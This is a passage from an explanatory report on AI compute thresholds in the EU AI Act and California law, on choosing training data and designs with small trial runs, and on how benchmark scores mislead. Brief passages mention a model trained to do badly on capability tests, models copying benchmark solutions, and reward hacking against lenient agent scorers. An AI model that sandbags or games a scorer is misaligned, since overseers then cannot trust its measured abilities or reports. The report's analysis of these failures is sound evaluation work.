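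At 20 tokens per parameter, the European threshold corresponds to a model of about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens, and the Californian one to about 910 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. A developer that wants to stay under either threshold can activate fewer parameters for each token, as DeepSeek did with a model whose pretraining took about a third of the European limit. It can adopt more efficient methods, or let the model use more compute on each answer, since neither law counts the compute used to run a model after training. It can also train on answers written by another firm's larger model, and so benefit from that firm's compute. The AI Act's recitals limit some of these options, because they count the compute for generating synthetic training data as well as pretraining and tuning.

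Better algorithms make a fixed compute threshold less effective over time, even if nobody tries to avoid it. Using the range given by Ho and colleagues, a training run of 10²⁵ operations three years from now would match a run of between 6 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations today. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold for this reason, and California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year.

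The main argument for the threshold is that it can be applied before training. A developer knows *N* and *D* in advance, so it can tell whether a planned run will cross the threshold, and the AI Act requires it to give notice within two weeks of knowing. Benchmarks cannot give this early warning because there is no model to test yet. Compute is also harder to understate than ability. A developer could train or prompt a model to do badly on a capability test, but a large run leaves hardware records and electricity bills.

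These advantages make compute a reasonable way to decide which models to examine more closely, and the AI Act mostly uses it this way. The provider of a model above the compute threshold may still argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or number of users.

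## Training loss and small trial runs as guides to data and design

A developer that has fixed its compute budget still has to choose a network design and training text. These choices also affect how capable the model will be, but testing every option at full size would take too much compute. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one training run at a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Developers therefore train a small model for each candidate design or dataset, compare the small models (usually by pretraining loss), and use the best design or dataset for the large model.

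Loss suits this purpose because it takes little compute to measure and is finely graded. A benchmark of 1,000 questions yields 1,000 right or wrong answers, while a million tokens of unseen text yield a million graded errors. Developers can also measure loss at any point in training. But the procedure depends on two inferences: that the candidate that wins among small models will also win among large ones, and that a model with lower loss will do better on downstream tasks, which people use to judge it after training.

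### From small models to large ones

Small models led Kaplan and colleagues to the wrong conclusion about how to divide compute, and many researchers now believe that models below about 100 million parameters are too erratic to learn from. Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning instead, based on their own fits to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 64 combinations of training settings per model size, the curve was clear but extrapolated poorly, whereas trying 256 let them accurately predict the losses of models of up to 268 million parameters.

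Few settings suit a very small model. When Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random, 7.9% of the draws came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The chance that at least one of four random draws gets that close is therefore about 28% at the smaller size and 73% at the larger. If a team compares two designs with four tries each, the result may mostly reflect which design happened to get better settings.

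Extrapolation from small runs has limits even when the runs are well tuned. Lourie and colleagues fitted the same curve to several different samples of 128 runs per size. The fits agreed near the data but diverged further from it, because they gave very different values for the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of size or text removes. The corrected Chinchilla formula shows why this quantity is hard to estimate from small models. For a model of 34 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter, it predicts a loss of about 4.2, of which 1.8 is irreducible and 2.4 comes from limited size and text. For Chinchilla, limited size and text add only 0.16. An error of 0.1 in the irreducible loss would hardly show among the small models, but it is more than half of the reduction still possible for Chinchilla.

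Lourie and colleagues tested their method on whether a transformer's normalisation layers should come before or after each block of computation, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers keep the numbers passing through the network within a steady range. They trained between 128 and 512 models of each design at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with fewer at the largest size, using about as much compute as five runs of a one-billion-parameter model. The design with the layers before each block was easier to tune and improved faster over these sizes, which matches current practice. When they extended the curves to larger sizes, that design stayed ahead if both were assumed to have the same irreducible loss, but the other eventually overtook it if each had its own. They therefore advise against choosing a design by its extrapolated loss alone, and give more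 weight to how the designs compare near the sizes trained.

### From loss to tasks

The second inference is weaker. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that accuracy follows a simple curve as loss falls. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) did so. Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

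- inverse, where accuracy gets worse as the model improves at predicting text
- nonmonotonic, where it rises and then falls, or the reverse
- noisy, where it improves too erratically to forecast
- trendless
- breakthrough, where it stays flat and then jumps

The 39% figure applies to one experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, accuracy changed direction in the study by Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in another team's models, which were tested with a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second team's models showed no trend, apparently because their losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie, Hu and Cho also acknowledge that better methods may make more tasks predictable. So a developer has to use its own models to check whether a task is predictable, rather than rely on published results.

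Part of the irregularity comes from how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores. A model gets a question right if it assigns the correct answer a higher probability than any wrong one. The table shows what happens on one invented question as a model improves.

| Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | Loss on the correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
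| 10% | 30% | 2.30 | Wrong |
| 25% | 30% | 1.39 | Wrong |
| 35% | 30% | 1.05 | Right |
| 40% | 45% | 0.92 | Wrong |

The loss on the correct answer falls at every step, while the score stays at zero, then jumps, then drops back. If many questions in a test follow this pattern, the overall score will also jump or drop back.

Comparing datasets is also difficult because some text is easier to predict, so a developer can't compare each model's loss on its own training text. The developer needs a common validation text that none of the models trained on, and Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of this text can reverse the result. They compared models trained on two collections of mostly web text, C4 and RedPajama, on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on program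 code in 100 languages. This is probably because RedPajama contains program code and C4 has very little. A C4 model that predicts code as well as a RedPajama model does is likely to be stronger in other respects.

### When equal loss means equal ability

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved versions of models) and changed one thing at a time: the training text, the network design, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the model's size, or the settings of the training algorithm. For each change, they tested whether models with the same loss on general text still had the same loss on the correct answers to test questions. Changing the training text shifted that relation a lot. Changing the tokenizer or the design had little effect, even when the researchers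 replaced Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back over all of it. Changing the size or training settings had almost no effect.

The table gives their results for models of about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens. Each loss is an average over five texts or five tests.

| Training text | Design | Loss on general text | Loss on correct test answers |
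|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |

Changing only the design changes the test results by at most 0.16, while changing only the training text changes them by up to 0.87. A developer who chose the training text by average loss would pick the Pile and get much worse test results than with FineWeb-Edu. The Pile's lead in the third column also depends on which validation texts are used, because one of the five comes from the Pile. Without that text, the Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu has the lower average, 3.53 against 3.57.

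The two findings are compatible, partly because they concern different measurements. Mayilvahanan and colleagues recorded the loss on correct answers, which changes smoothly, while Lourie, Hu and Cho mostly recorded accuracy. Mamba never did better than chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, yet its loss on correct answers followed the predicted curve throughout.

The findings also concern different questions. Suppose that accuracy on some task first falls and then rises as loss improves. Two designs trained on the same text can both follow that curve exactly. Equal loss then always means equal accuracy, which is what a developer needs to compare the designs. But predicting how well the large model will do requires a simple curve, and a developer who has seen only the falling part of this one will forecast the rest wrongly. The two studies agree about datasets. The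 reversals that Lourie, Hu and Cho found came from comparing different training texts, which is the one change that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found to break the relation.

Lourie and colleagues, in their work on small models, use loss to compare designs trained on the same data. They argue that a design which reaches every level of loss with less compute also reaches every level of ability with less compute, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be. Perhaps the most important limitation of this approach, they say, is that loss by itself can't be used to compare datasets.

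The first half has exceptions. On FineWeb-Edu, Llama had a slightly lower loss than Mamba on general text but a higher loss on the tests, so a small advantage in loss isn't enough to choose between two designs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect that one common design choice, using the same table of numbers to read tokens in and to predict them, shifts the relation. They also mention a method that adds layers during training and changes how loss translates into accuracy. Checking for such exceptions takes little effort. In the normalisation study, Lourie and colleagues plotted accuracy on a few easy tests against loss and found that the models of both designs fell on one curve.

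### How developers choose training text

Most training text comes from web crawls, which contain far more text than developers want to use. Developers remove duplicates, discard pages that break simple rules, such as a limit on repetition, and then usually apply a quality classifier. This is a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles examples the developer considers good. The developer keeps the pages above some threshold, often the best 10% or 20%.

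The examples used to train a classifier define what it counts as quality, and they vary widely: some developers use pages rated as educational, while others use instructions paired with good answers. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering by quality improved results significantly even though it removed text, but that the properties of a dataset were a poor guide to the effect of filtering. The classifier rated academic and biomedical text among the worst, yet performance on questions in those fields improved the most. Models trained on text that had been most heavily filtered for toxicity wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising it.

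The developer also has to set mixing weights, the shares of web pages, code, books and other sources in the final dataset. It can train small models on many mixtures, estimate how the loss or score depends on the shares, and then calculate the best mixture. The result depends on what the developer measures, so if the validation text is mostly code, the calculated mixture will contain a lot of code. The developer can use less compute by taking a partly trained model, continuing its training on each candidate source for a while and comparing the gains.

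Nobody can predict the effects of these choices, so developers compare the options by training small models. For years they had little idea how often the best option for small models was also the best for large ones, because checking requires training large models on the rejected datasets too. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DataDecide*. They built 25 datasets, using different sources, filters and mixtures, and trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained each model three times, varying the starting parameters and the order of the text. The 1,050 runs took about 820,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. Full runs used 100 tokens per parameter, but below 1 billion parameters, two of the three repetitions stopped after a quarter of the planned compute. For each of the 300 possible pairs of datasets, the researchers then checked whether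 the dataset that did better with small models also did better with billion-parameter models, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

Comparing two datasets by training 150-million-parameter models on them identified the better one for large models about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is good accuracy for small runs that each take only about 2% of the compute of a large one. Accuracy depends heavily on the test used to compare the models. Results on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, predicted the better dataset with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that some other tests needed. Results on BoolQ were hardly better than guessing until the trial models were nearly as large as the full-size ones.

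The 80% figure warrants caution because it covers a sevenfold increase in model size, up to a billion parameters, and the largest models have hundreds of times as many. It also counts all mistakes the same, whether the two datasets were almost equally good or far apart in quality.

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given size, as is usual for the sake of fairness. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to this practice in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*. They argue that the best dataset is the one that gives the best results once the settings are tuned to it, because in a large company one team typically chooses the data and another then tunes the settings to that data. Using models of 125 million parameters, they compared DCLM, a popular filtered web dataset, with a version from which duplicates had been removed more strictly.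 DCLM did better on both loss and five benchmarks at one ordinary learning rate, but worse on both at a slightly higher rate that was also ordinary.

Their explanation starts from a single training step with learning rate *η*. The step changes the validation loss by approximately

−*η* × (alignment) + ½*η*² × (curvature)

Alignment measures how much the adjustments that reduce loss on the training text also reduce it on the validation text. Curvature measures how much a long training step reduces that benefit. Suppose dataset X has an alignment of 1 and a curvature of 8, and dataset Y has 0.9 and 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, X is better, reducing the loss by 0.0096 compared with 0.0088 for Y. At 0.1, Y is better, reducing it by 0.07 compared with 0.06 for X. At very small learning rates, the effect of curvature is negligible, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the data.

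Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This produces poor models, but the developer needs them only to rank datasets. In a test with 23 datasets, they compared the small models' rankings with those from larger models tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at low rates for all three small models they tried. If the results follow a normal distribution, the small models put at most 78% of pairs of datasets in the right order at standard rates, and at least 88% at low rates. At standard rates, even the best of the few top-ranked datasets could give a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best available dataset.

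This improvement takes few resources and is easy for developers to test. However, the main figures are for rankings by loss on a common validation text, so they mostly support the inference from small models to large ones. Wang and colleagues also found better agreement on benchmarks, but their largest models had only about a billion parameters.

### Which tests can tell small models apart

If developers can't use loss to choose between datasets, they need task results from small models, but small models fail at many tasks. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a property that would identify the useful tests among 30 benchmarks. They define signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. For example,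 a billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 percentage points over its last 30 checkpoints, although the model was hardly changing.

The ratio of the spread between models' scores to the noise in those scores predicted whether a benchmark would lead to correct choices between datasets, with a correlation of 0.79. Neither the spread nor the noise predicted this alone. A noisy test can therefore still be useful if it spreads the models far apart, while low noise doesn't help if all the models get about the same score.

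Adding questions doesn't always help. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, using only the 16 subjects with the highest ratios gave 2.6 percentage points more correct decisions than using the full test. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may point to badly written questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance would produce about 7, so this is weak evidence. Dropping subjects also means that the developer will choose the data that is best for the remaining 16 rather than for all 57.

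A more effective change is to measure the probability that the model gives to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. Heineman and colleagues use bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. The table shows the effect on a few benchmarks. The ratios are for billion-parameter models, and the decisions about those models are based on results from 150-million-parameter ones.

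| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Correct decisions, usual score | Correct decisions, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues) | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74% | 95% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
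| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |

Small models solve so few GSM8K problems that choosing between data or designs by their scores is no better than chance. The probability they assign to the correct solution still differs from model to model, which gives some information about which choice is better.

The improvement in the last two columns may be smaller than it looks. Heineman and colleagues define a correct decision by applying the same measure to the small and large models, so part of the gain could show only that small models' probabilities predict large models' probabilities. Magnusson and colleagues ran a stricter test of whether small models' probabilities predict large models' accuracy. For two programming benchmarks, the share of correct decisions rose from near chance to about 80%. For two mathematics benchmarks, it stayed near chance and exceeded 80% only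 when they judged the large models by probability too. Small runs are therefore a less reliable guide to choosing data for mathematical ability than the table suggests.

### Forecasting task results

Comparing datasets at one model size is reliable only if their ranking stays the same as models grow. If one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones, a trial on small models will pick the wrong dataset for a large one. The alternative is to train models of several sizes on each dataset and extrapolate. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models made a two-step version of this method well known, which uses compute to predict the loss on a task's correct answers, then uses that loss to predict accuracy. Meta used such forecasts to compare candidate data mixtures.

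Magnusson and colleagues tested a version with these two formulas:

*L* = *A*/*C*ᵅ + *E*

accuracy = *a*/(1 + e^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*

In the first, loss *L* falls with compute *C* towards a floor *E*. The second is an S-shaped curve that rises from *b*, roughly the score from guessing, to *a* + *b* as loss falls. *L*₀ is the loss at the midpoint and *k* sets the steepness.

Errors in the predicted loss carry over into the predicted accuracy. If accuracy rises from 25% to 100% and *k* is −5, an error of 0.05 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points at the steepest point of the curve. That may well exceed the difference between the datasets. If all the small models are still on the flat lower part of the curve, their results also provide almost no information about where accuracy starts to rise.

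Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating, and none led to better decisions than comparing models at a single size with the same compute. They often saw the curves cross, but couldn't easily distinguish real crossings from noise. The accuracy of Heineman and colleagues' forecasts varied just as much by task. Using models of up to a billion parameters, they predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores with an error of 4.3% on MMLU and 38.6% on GSM8K.

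In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to make the forecast instead of using a fixed formula. They trained it on 144 of the DataDecide runs, with results on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the remaining accuracies. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curve, even though the curve used the true future loss. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the better score 76.6% of the time, and the curve did so 63.7% of the time.

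The network also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters, on a design that wasn't a pure transformer, and on tasks it wasn't trained on. About 90% of the improvement came from learning the typical shapes of accuracy curves, and the rest came from the token probabilities. Giving the network the average loss as well as the accuracies did not improve its forecasts, which suggests that averaging discards useful information. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers, so results may differ for tasks that require writing. Because the forecast needs data from the first fifth of a run, it can help a developer stop a poor run early but not choose which runs to start.

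### When a filter selects text that resembles the tests

Choosing data by task results avoids the problems of loss but creates a new one. Suppose a developer tries 50 quality filters and judges each by how small models trained on the filtered data score on MMLU and ARC. The winning filter may have kept text that teaches more science and history, which is what the developer wanted. It may also have kept more pages written like exam questions, which familiarise the model with the format, or pages that contain the test questions themselves. All three raise the scores, so the developer can't tell from the scores alone why the filter won.

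The results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that a filter's effect can vary widely between benchmarks. Their Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu, whose filter selects educational pages, had a loss of 2.14 on MMLU's correct answers, against 5.04 for the model trained on C4. It also did much better on ARC. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which are about everyday situations, the C4 model was slightly better (2.94 against 3.01, and 3.73 against 3.94). A team that tested only exam questions would see a large improvement and miss the slightly worse results elsewhere. It is also unclear from these figures how much of the gain on MMLU comes from knowledge and how much from familiarity with the format.

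Some direct evidence supports the third possibility, contamination. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, reports that some neural quality filters tend to increase the share of leaked benchmark questions in the training text. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a filter keeps 10% of all pages but 80% of those containing test questions, because they look educational, the share of such pages rises eightfold. Leaks can also be indirect. *Gaperon* suggests that web crawls contain many pages from WikiHow, which is a source for some of HellaSwag's material, and that data selection affects how often a model sees them.

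It is unclear how much this inflates scores in practice. The Gaperon models scored substantially higher when full test sets were included in their training text late in the run, but the paper describes such heavy leakage as unlikely in ordinary pretraining. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes between training on test items and optimising for a benchmark without training on its items, and choosing a filter by test scores can lead to either.

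A developer can check for both effects. Comparing the share of pages that overlap with test questions before and after filtering shows whether the filter concentrates them. To detect the subtler effect, the developer can choose a filter using one group of tests, then evaluate it on a second group that covers similar knowledge in a different format, such as written answers instead of multiple choice. If scores rise on the first group but not the second, the filter has probably selected for the style of the tests.

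## Public benchmarks as targets

Public benchmarks can influence several development decisions besides the choice of data filter. A team usually starts by picking a suite of tests, often the ones its rivals report, and uses it to compare checkpoints and data mixtures. It may then look for training text that resembles the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and kept the top 10% of the text. In post-training, the team may write practice tasks in the style of the suite. Finally, it chooses which version to release, partly by test scores, and publishes that version's scores.

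By then, the benchmark suite is no longer a held-out test, even if no test question entered the training data. The published score can be misleading in four ways, each of which leaves different evidence.

| Failure | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data contains test items or their answers | The model recites solutions, or solves tasks whose description omits something the answer needs |
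| Training on the test task | The model practises the kind of question on the test without seeing the questions | Its lead disappears when the format changes or when rivals get the same practice |
| Selective reporting | The developer publishes the best of several versions, runs or settings | The score drops when someone tests the released model again |
| Faulty scorer or harness | The grading is wrong, or the software that runs the model helps or hinders it | Correct answers fail, wrong ones pass, or one model gets very different scores |

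### Contamination

Test items leak into training data because most benchmarks, or the materials their creators used, are public. Developers usually search for exact matches and delete them. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which reviews earlier research on leakage, notes that this search misses paraphrased questions and datasets that others have derived from a benchmark. Repeated testing on the same benchmark also leaks information, because the scores influence the developer's choices.

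A thorough search therefore has to compare meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks for agents (models that do multi-step work with software tools) with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looked for shared passages, near-duplicates and overlaps in meaning. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model because they don't have its training data, so they have to infer contamination from how the model behaves.

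The fullest public example is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a fault or missing feature, and passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that isn't in the description. The model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

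OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. The results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training, but they don't show how much this raised each model's score.

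### Training on the test task

A developer can remove every test item and still gain an advantage by training its model on similar questions. To measure this, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models, meaning models without post-training, of between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split them at November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instructions and question-and-answer text to pretraining. They then fitted

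accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN*

Here *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is pretraining compute, and *c* is the point where accuracy starts to rise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU, the exam-style test, and 19 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

The researchers then trained all the models on the same material before testing them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The table shows the newer models' lead in percentage points.

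| Test | Format | Lead as released | Lead after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | Written solution | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | Likeliest continuation | 0.1 | |
| ARC-Challenge | Multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | Likeliest continuation | 1.2 | |
| HellaSwag | Multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last four rows suggest that memorised answers aren't the main cause. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are normally scored by which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and the newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers listed the possible answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by a large margin on the same questions. Models that had memorised the answers would probably have led in both formats. Conversely, scoring MMLU by the most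 likely continuation reduced the newer models' lead to 0.8 points.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They trained some of the older models on the practice material, and these models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without that training. Training both groups further on the same material removed the difference.

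Equal practice also changed comparisons between model families. As released, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models clearly beat Meta's Llama 2 models, and the Pythia models, an older research series, scored no better than chance. After equal practice, all three families improved with compute along nearly the same line. The apparent gain since November 2023 in the best accuracy at each compute budget shrank about sixfold.

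The researchers don't consider such training cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. The training can also benefit users directly, since a model that can already solve school mathematics problems when it is released is more convenient than one that needs tuning first. But it is a mistake to conclude from a higher MMLU score that a model knows more, because it may only be better at answering multiple-choice questions.

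### Selective reporting

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which anyone can submit a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons. Most of the team worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They found that some developers had tested many anonymous versions of a model and published only one score. Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, or 43 including those on the image leaderboard.

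The best of several noisy scores is too high on average, as in the earlier example of picking the best of 100 candidates, but the size of the error is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in its summary of findings, based on a simulation, though a later passage gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

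Singh and colleagues also ran a real trial, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the error ranges, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but choosing the best score from many tests turns such noise into an inflated score. If the ranges are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests would follow if more votes halved the standard error. Noise therefore probably inflates the best score by 10 to 20 points, which can move a model several places up the ranking but is far less than 100 points.

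LMArena also argues that the inflation disappears as users cast new votes after release, and that a leaderboard is meant to find a developer's best model. New votes correct for luck, but not for tuning a model to what voters like, because the tuned model keeps winning. They also can't correct the score of a version that the developer never releases. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in early April 2025, and users were puzzled because they found it no better than lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version Meta had entered was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one it released.

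By September 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* allowed only publicly available models on the leaderboard and marked scores from private testing as preliminary until enough new votes had come in. Any developer could still test several versions privately if there was capacity.

Private testing also gives developers the users' prompts, which they can train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a fixed training budget from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to the live leaderboard. The gain still looks like another case of training on the test task.

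Developers can also be selective about the conditions they report. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces OpenAI's scores on AIME, an American mathematics contest. For o1, OpenAI took the majority answer of 64 attempts, and for o3 the majority of eight. For GPT-5, it seems to have dropped majority voting and added software tools. A footnote to the GPT-5 results warned against comparing scores with and without tools, but a plot of the published scores over time will still mix changes in the models with changes in how they were tested.

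### Faults in the scorer and the harness

A benchmark can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description didn't specify, such as a particular function name. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

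The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a model had often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full set. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%. The other 362 problems may also contain faults. An audit of failures will tend to miss tests that are too lenient, because models usually pass those.

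OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. After auditing that benchmark too, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were found to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by someone who audited the whole set alone, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

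The agent review found that in 4.1% of all tasks the main fault was a test so lenient that incomplete work could pass. About 23% had faults that should make correct work fail, so the highest fair score is about 77%. The best model scored higher. Either the reviewers were too strict about some tasks, or the model passed them by guessing what the hidden tests checked for or by knowing the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives evidence for the last explanation. It reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

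Even on a sound benchmark, the same model can get different scores, because scores also depend on the harness, which determines the model's instructions and tools. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. By comparison, the best published score on that benchmark rose by six points in the six months before OpenAI's review.

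For open models, the hosting company also affects benchmark scores. Some hosts rejected requests or cut answers short, and Epoch AI counted any request that kept failing as a wrong answer. The interface can also have a large effect. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer service tasks.

Published scores on question-and-answer benchmarks are more stable, and so more trustworthy, than those on agent benchmarks. When Epoch AI varied the prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, an open model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the variation expected by chance. Developers' reported scores for their own models on this test also matched independent runs.

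The choice of harness greatly changed one model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others. The higher score is a better guide to what the model can do with software designed for it. Epoch AI makes the same distinction for agent benchmarks in general, and warns that fitting the harness to each model encourages tuning to the test.

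Agent benchmarks may also give a model credit for work it hasn't done. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley audited eight prominent ones in 2026 and obtained high scores on all of them, most close to perfect, without solving the tasks. A developer that trains a model against such a scorer risks reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the scorer instead of doing the tasks.

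### Whether rankings survive

Despite these failures, a benchmark can be useful for choosing between models, because it only has to rank them correctly. The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Researchers had compared image classifiers on the same test images for years when Recht and colleagues built a new test set in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking was largely the same. Gains on the old test corresponded to slightly larger gains on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell mainly because the new images were somewhat harder, and that years of reusing the old test had contributed little.

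The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers behind the equal-practice experiments, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway.

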